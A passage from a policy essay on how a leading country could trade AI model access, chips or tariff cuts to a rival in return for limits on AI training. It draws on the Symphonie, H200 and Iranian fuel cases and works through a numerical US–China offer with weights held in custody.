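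By the delay argument, the fuel was a modest benefit, worth a modest concession, because it would have supplied only one small reactor and Iran could see that it would be able to supply that reactor itself. In return, Iran would have sent abroad its stock of enriched uranium, which was its main bargaining asset. On these figures the offer looks too small, although an Iranian government mainly interested in medicine could have accepted it and lost little, since it would have rebuilt the stock.

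The risk of non-delivery explains at least as much. Iran would have handed over its uranium first and then waited a year for suppliers it had reason to doubt. The United States had stopped supplying the reactor after the 1979 revolution. In the 1970s Iran had also lent $1bn to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and bought a stake in it, but never received any enriched uranium from it. Iran's counter-proposal removed this risk but left the other countries with the one that worried them.

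Iranian politics may have mattered just as much. Ahmadinejad at first spoke well of the plan, but he had won a disputed election that June, and his opponents on both sides of politics attacked him for giving away the nation's uranium. Iranian leaders may also have wanted the 20% material itself, not just reactor fuel. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so the programme shortened Iran's route to a bomb while the reactor gave the programme a civilian purpose.

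Iran's half of the bargain lost value too. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to send 1,200kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for fuel within a year, close to the terms Iran had resisted in the autumn. But by then Iran had about 2,400kg, so the shipment would have removed only half of its stock, and it intended to go on enriching to 20%. The United States rejected the deal, and on 9 June the Security Council imposed new sanctions. When a leader waits while its rival advances, the concession it asked for can lose value along with the benefit it offered.

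Iran did agree to stop enriching uranium to 20% in November 2013, in an interim agreement with the United States and five other powers. By then it had produced more than 400kg of uranium enriched to that level. In return it got partial relief from sanctions, which the White House valued at about $7bn. Iranian engineers could learn to make reactor fuel, but they could not unfreeze Iran's oil money. Sanctions had become far harsher since 2009 and Iran had a new president, so the better choice of benefit was only one reason Iran agreed. The United States left the full agreement that followed in 2018, and in January 2021 Iran resumed enriching to 20%.

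### What three cases can show

The three offers would have saved their recipients different amounts of time, based on when each recipient made its own version or is expected to.

| Offer | Time it would have saved | What the leader asked for | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches for Symphonie | 5 years | No commercial use of the satellites | Accepted, and built a rocket |
| H200 chips for China | 1 to 2 years in quality, longer in quantity | Revenue from the sales, with minerals in the background | Took a small part, and kept building chips |
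| Fuel for Iran | A little over 1 year | Most of its enriched uranium | Would not accept the terms, and made fuel |

The outcomes follow the order the delay claim would predict. The recipient that stood to save the most time accepted, and the one that stood to save the least rejected the terms. This is weak support, because three cases would fall into this order one time in six even if delay had no effect. The demands also grew from the top of the table to the bottom, so the table does not show whether the outcomes reflect shorter delays or larger demands.

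The cases suggest that catch-up time is not fixed. It changed with the recipient's own effort, which the leader's conduct affected. American restrictions helped French ministers argue for Ariane, and the H20 ban gave Beijing another reason to direct orders to Huawei. Iran started enriching to 20% within four months of the Vienna talks. A leader that offers a benefit on irritating or unreliable terms may shorten the recipient's catch-up time and so reduce the value of its own offer.

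Accepting an offer also did not lead any recipient to close its own programme. France and West Germany accepted the American launches but still funded Ariane, and ByteDance and Tencent took their H200s under a policy designed to protect Huawei. In both cases the leader had not asked for the programme to stop, so these examples do not show whether a rival would shut one down for a large enough benefit. A shutdown is the concession that matters most in the AI proposals.

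The choice of cases also limits what they show. All three recipients ended up making their own version or are well on the way, which is why they are good examples of countries that could. Countries that accepted an offer and then let their own efforts lapse are easy to miss, because they have no rocket or enrichment plant to draw attention to them. In 1976, for instance, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, under American pressure, and went on to build a large nuclear power industry with foreign help. A fair count would need many cases, including quiet acceptances, and would have to record how long each government believed at the time that it would need to build its own version.

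The table uses hindsight, except for China, whose dates are still Huawei's plans. In 1974 nobody knew that Ariane would fly in five years, and a European official who remembered Europa's failures might have guessed ten years, or never. If the recipients expected to need longer than they did, the offers looked more valuable to them than the table suggests, and distrust, politics or the wish to be independent must explain more of the refusals.

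## Designing an offer that keeps its value, and signs that it has failed

None of the recipients in those three cases had to give up its own programme. A leader that wants a rival to limit its AI training is seeking a larger concession, usually from a country only months behind. In such an offer, a few clauses can change what the same benefit is worth to the rival by tens of billions of dollars.

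### Offering early

At the illustrative $100bn a year and 5% discount rate used so far, a rival eight months behind could accept a three-year limit costing it up to $24bn a year in return for the leader's best model. A rival four months behind could accept a limit costing up to half as much.

The limit also weakens with time. Most treaty proposals would regulate training runs above a certain amount of compute (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so developers can train stronger models each year without crossing a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI.

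Promises of good behaviour may also be easier to believe early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage from AI. It finds this hard when adversaries are already confident that the United States will win and abuse its position, and much more promising while they are unsure. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also favour making a deal with China before Beijing turns its whole industrial base to AI.

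The main difficulty is that a country comfortably ahead may not want to bargain. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A rival that knows the leader will offer benefits in return for restraint could also speed up first so that it can demand more.

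A drafter can partly avoid this problem by starting with a small request. *The Closing Window* suggests that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models are. China would give up far less by sharing this information than by limiting training, so a delay of a few months could be enough in exchange. Inspectors would also need the same information to check a limit later.

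### Making the benefit last as long as the concession

A single transfer is enough to secure only a short or minor concession, so the leader can either ask for less time or keep supplying new models.

A limit that lasted only eight months would be easy to accept, but it would barely justify the work of setting up inspections. The rival could also stockpile chips during those months and start a huge training run the day the limit expired. Renewable terms are a compromise, in which the United States would offer each new model in exchange for another eight months of restraint. Both governments would have regular chances to leave, which would make the deal easier to sign but less useful to anyone planning several years ahead.

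A continuing supply of models suits a longer limit better, but each delivery makes the rival more dependent. If the limit held China's own models roughly where they were, after two years China would be using American systems more than two years ahead of anything it could make. A cut-off then would hurt China far more than one in the first month.

The threshold should be chosen as carefully as the length. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would have governments revise the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. If the threshold stayed fixed, China would give up less each year as algorithms improved. If officials kept lowering it, China would continue to give up a lot, and could not know how much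 when it signed. The offer should therefore set the rule for revisions, and perhaps increase the benefit whenever a revision tightens the limit.

### Adding benefits that catching up does not supply

Trade concessions are the most obvious addition, and some evidence suggests that they make agreements work. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. A bilateral "Board of Trade" is already meant to settle tariff cuts on $30bn of non-sensitive goods in each direction. A drafter could tie part of those cuts to AI, though China may object to making further concessions for cuts it already expected.

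Promises about how the leader will use AI also keep their value. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China could not obtain such American restraint by building a better model, though it has to take the promise largely on trust.

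On stronger guarantees, Aarne and Petrie call it "a big ask" for a state to share or forgo a major technological advantage. They think states might prefer narrower promises, such as not developing AI technologies that would undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. In the long term, checking even that promise would mean monitoring a state's whole research system, so a drafter should give such a guarantee little weight until inspectors have some way to test it.

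The value of an offer also depends on what the rival wants from AI. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese models may already be good enough for much of that, so an American model that is eight months ahead could benefit China less than its test scores suggest. Computers to run models on a large scale would be more useful, though Beijing has been rationing imports of them.

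### Protecting the rival against a cut-off

The rival needs protection from a cut-off only for as long as it would take to replace the benefit. For chips, spare parts or payments, the leader can therefore deliver about eight months' worth in advance and keep topping it up. If the rival cheated, the leader would lose whatever it had delivered in advance, but it would not have handed over three years of benefits on the first day.

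Nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers, but a neutral third party could hold a copy of the weights and release it if the leader stopped providing access. The IAEA's bank of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan is similar, and exists to supply countries whose normal fuel deliveries fail. A third party can also hold money. In 1981 the United States moved nearly $8bn of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under Algeria's control, and Algeria released the money once the American hostages had left Iran.

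Custody shifts the problem of trust to the custodian, which would have to keep the weights safe from spies, including both parties' own, and decide who had broken the agreement. If the weights went to China whenever access stopped, China could cheat, wait for the United States to cut off access in response, and collect them. So the custodian should release them only if the United States stopped access without good cause, and both governments would have to accept its judgement during a dispute.

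The rival can also protect itself by keeping a reserve programme, which a limit on only the largest training runs would allow. But a reserve programme also shortens the route to a secret breakout.

### One offer from start to finish

Suppose the United States offers China access to today's best American model. In return, China agrees not to train models above a set amount of compute for three years. China is eight months behind, the lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and access is worth $100bn a year more to China than its own models. The limit costs China $30bn a year, and the discount rate is 5%. All the numbers except the lag are invented.

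By the delay formula, having the model eight months sooner is worth $66bn, assuming American access continues for eight months after the limit ends, while China builds its own equivalent. If access and the limit ended on the same day, China would only postpone its eight-month wait from the first year to the fourth, and the offer would be worth only $9bn. This mistake would be easy to make, since a shared end date looks tidy and fair.

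Three years of the limit would cost China $84bn at today's value, so the offer is already $18bn short.

The risk of a cut-off makes the offer worth much less. Suppose China sees a 10% chance each year that Washington will stop access, and the agreement binds China to the limit for three years regardless. There is then about a one-in-four chance that China loses the model while it is still forbidden to build a replacement. If that happened, China would go without one for more than two years on average, compared with the eight months it would have waited had it refused the offer. The offer's value falls from $66bn to $13bn, and the shortfall grows to $71bn.

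At a 30% yearly risk, the offer would be worth less than nothing to China even if the limit were free.

Most of the shortfall comes from the lack of a clause ending the limit on the day access stops. With that clause, China could start rebuilding at once and would lose at most eight months' use of the model. The offer would be worth $48bn, and the expected cost of the limit would fall to $72bn because the limit might end early. Without the clause, China would probably still abandon the limit after a cut-off, but Washington could treat that as a violation and punish it.

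Next, the United States deposits the weights with a custodian. If the custodian is reliable and China has the computers to run the model, China can still use it after a cut-off. The offer is then worth the full $66bn again, and the gap falls to about $7bn.

The United States could close the gap by lowering duties on $30bn of Chinese goods by 17 percentage points for as long as the agreement lasted. That would save about $5bn a year, worth $12bn over the term. American importers would keep some of the saving, so the cut might have to be deeper. China would then come out about $5bn ahead.

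| Version of the offer | Worth to China | Cost of the limit | China's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, ignoring cut-off risk | $66bn | $84bn | −$18bn |
| First draft, 10% yearly cut-off risk | $13bn | $84bn | −$71bn |
| Limit lapses if access stops | $48bn | $72bn | −$24bn |
| The same, with weights in custody | $66bn | $72bn | −$7bn |
| The same, with a tariff cut | $78bn | $72bn | +$5bn |

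(Rounding makes some rows look a billion out.)

Washington could shorten the limit to two and a half years instead of cutting tariffs, which would leave China about $3bn ahead.

The result depends heavily on the $30bn a year, which may be too low. China would end the three years well behind an American industry that had kept training, and a government that feared this would put the cost far higher. At $50bn a year, the limit would cost China $121bn. To cover that, the United States could also share the model it releases a year into the agreement. If that model added another $100bn a year, sharing it would be worth $56bn to China at signing, just enough when added to the value of the first model. An American limit on its own largest runs would also help by reducing how far behind China ended up.

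Custody also makes the deal worth more to China when a cut-off is more likely. With the weights in custody and no tariff cut, China loses $7bn if it sees a 10% yearly risk of cut-off but gains about $10bn if it sees a 30% risk, because after a cut-off it would have the model and be free of the limit. This gives Washington a strong reason to keep supplying access and Beijing a reason to provoke it into stopping. The rule for deciding who broke the agreement therefore matters as much as the security of the weights.

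These calculations cover only whether China would sign. The agreement would also need inspectors who could catch a secret training run in time, and the United States would have to consider three years of Chinese restraint worth the lost tariff revenue and the risk to its model weights.

### Making the rival's catch-up take longer

The leader could lengthen the delay that the offer removes instead of improving the terms. In the worked example, if there were no cut-off risk, a lead of just over ten months would cover the $84bn cost of the limit, and a lead of a year would make the model worth $98bn. Anthropic hopes tighter controls would secure a lead of one to two years, which it says would give Washington significant leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate.

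There is some sign of that leverage. Xi gave Trump an unusually warm airport welcome for the November summit, even though new American chip rules had come out days earlier. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump is Xi's best option. But China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and the summit produced no major breakthrough. The controls may have made Beijing more eager to talk but no more willing to limit its AI.

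Critics object first that controls make the rival more self-reliant. Brundage and Werner accept that controls have slowed China's progress, but think they only delay its development of very powerful AI. They say the shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers to use them more efficiently, and give DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. They also expect diminishing returns from adding compute, which would make it harder for the United States to stay far ahead just by having more of it.

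Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute, so a shortage slows that work. It adds that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and that its chipmakers are still far behind. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the fear that imports would slow China's own efforts.

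The dates support Anthropic on one point, since the controls cannot have started a policy that was already under way. But the controls may have strengthened that policy by sending Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia. The controls' effect on model development is easier to judge. Chinese laboratories have stayed only months behind partly by using foreign chips, so losing those chips should slow them for at least a few years, even if Huawei gains in the longer run.

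The second objection is that controls make the rival expect to be cut off. In the worked example, under the first draft's terms, lengthening China's catch-up time from eight months to twelve would raise the offer's value from $13bn to $36bn. If the same controls led Beijing to raise its estimate of the yearly cut-off risk from 10% to about 15%, the whole gain would disappear. Such a rise is easy to imagine after the reversals of 2025 and 2026. China's foreign ministry describes American controls as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, and a government that believes this will expect more coercion.

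This is a good reason for a leader to settle the lapse clause and the custodian before tightening anything. If the weights were in reliable custody, Beijing's suspicion would no longer make access less valuable to it.

Brundage and Werner also warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might react in more dangerous ways, such as cutting corners on safety, hurrying its plans for Taiwan or building an enormous data centre faster than the United States could. They wrote in April 2025 that Chinese leaders did not yet seem to see AI this way. The leading country's own companies also lose business. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44bn to $62bn in data-centre revenue in the following year, though Nvidia expects to sell the chips elsewhere.

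A leader that tightens controls in order to bargain must eventually stop and make the offer. Qian found that the implicit American answer to how large a lead would be enough was "the larger, the better". On that view, every month gained is a reason to wait for another. A government serious about a deal would decide beforehand to make the offer at, say, a ten-month lead, and would tell the other side.

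On balance, tighter controls probably raise the value of an American offer for a year or two, but only if Washington protects China against a cut-off and makes the offer. If it doesn't do both, the controls mostly give China more reasons to refuse.

### Signs that an offer is not working

The clearest sign that an offer has failed is that the rival does not take it up, as with the H200 chips that sat undelivered in Hong Kong. Chinese companies wanted the chips, which suggests that the refusal came from government policy, and a lower price would not change that. Less than a week after Nvidia stopped its shipments, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that Trump had said he was willing to sell. The spokesman said only that China had already made its position on export controls clear. Governments do say such things in public while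 bargaining in private, so the undelivered chips are better evidence than the statement.

A rival's spending on substitutes is harder to interpret as a sign of failure, because it may have begun before the offer. China was funding its own chips long before anyone offered it American ones. The leader should look for a change after the offer, such as a new programme aimed at what was offered or orders that the government redirects to domestic suppliers. Iran's decision to make its own reactor fuel was a clear case of such a change.

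Sometimes the rival asks only for things the leader cannot take back, such as weights instead of access, delivered chips instead of rented ones, or, in Iran's case, finished fuel at the moment it hands over its uranium. This usually means that it wants the benefit but expects to be cut off. Offering more access would help little, since the rival already discounts it heavily, but custody or advance deliveries would address its fear. A rival that planned to break the agreement would make the same requests. If offered a neutral custodian, however, a rival that wanted the weights for themselves would keep asking for direct delivery, while one that feared a cut-off should welcome the offer.

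The rival may also accept the benefit and carry on as before. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, expected Beijing to let in some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while staying focused on technological self-sufficiency. That did not breach the terms, because Washington had not asked China to slow down. Under a training limit, the same behaviour would matter a great deal. Inspectors would look for large training runs split into pieces below the threshold, work moved to data centres abroad, and chips missing from the declared sites. If a Chinese laboratory matched the American model while staying within the rules, the limit would no longer be effective, and access would no longer save China any time.

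Metered access also lets the leader see how much the rival's users rely on the model. A steady fall in Chinese use would suggest that local models were replacing it, perhaps months before any test showed this. A sudden rise in long, systematic queries might mean that developers were distilling the model.

China has the most to gain by leaving just after it signs, when nearly all of the limit still lies ahead, so the early months need the closest monitoring. Leaving later would free it from less of the limit but still mean eight months without the model. If China has secretly built a replacement, though, it could leave at any time and lose very little.
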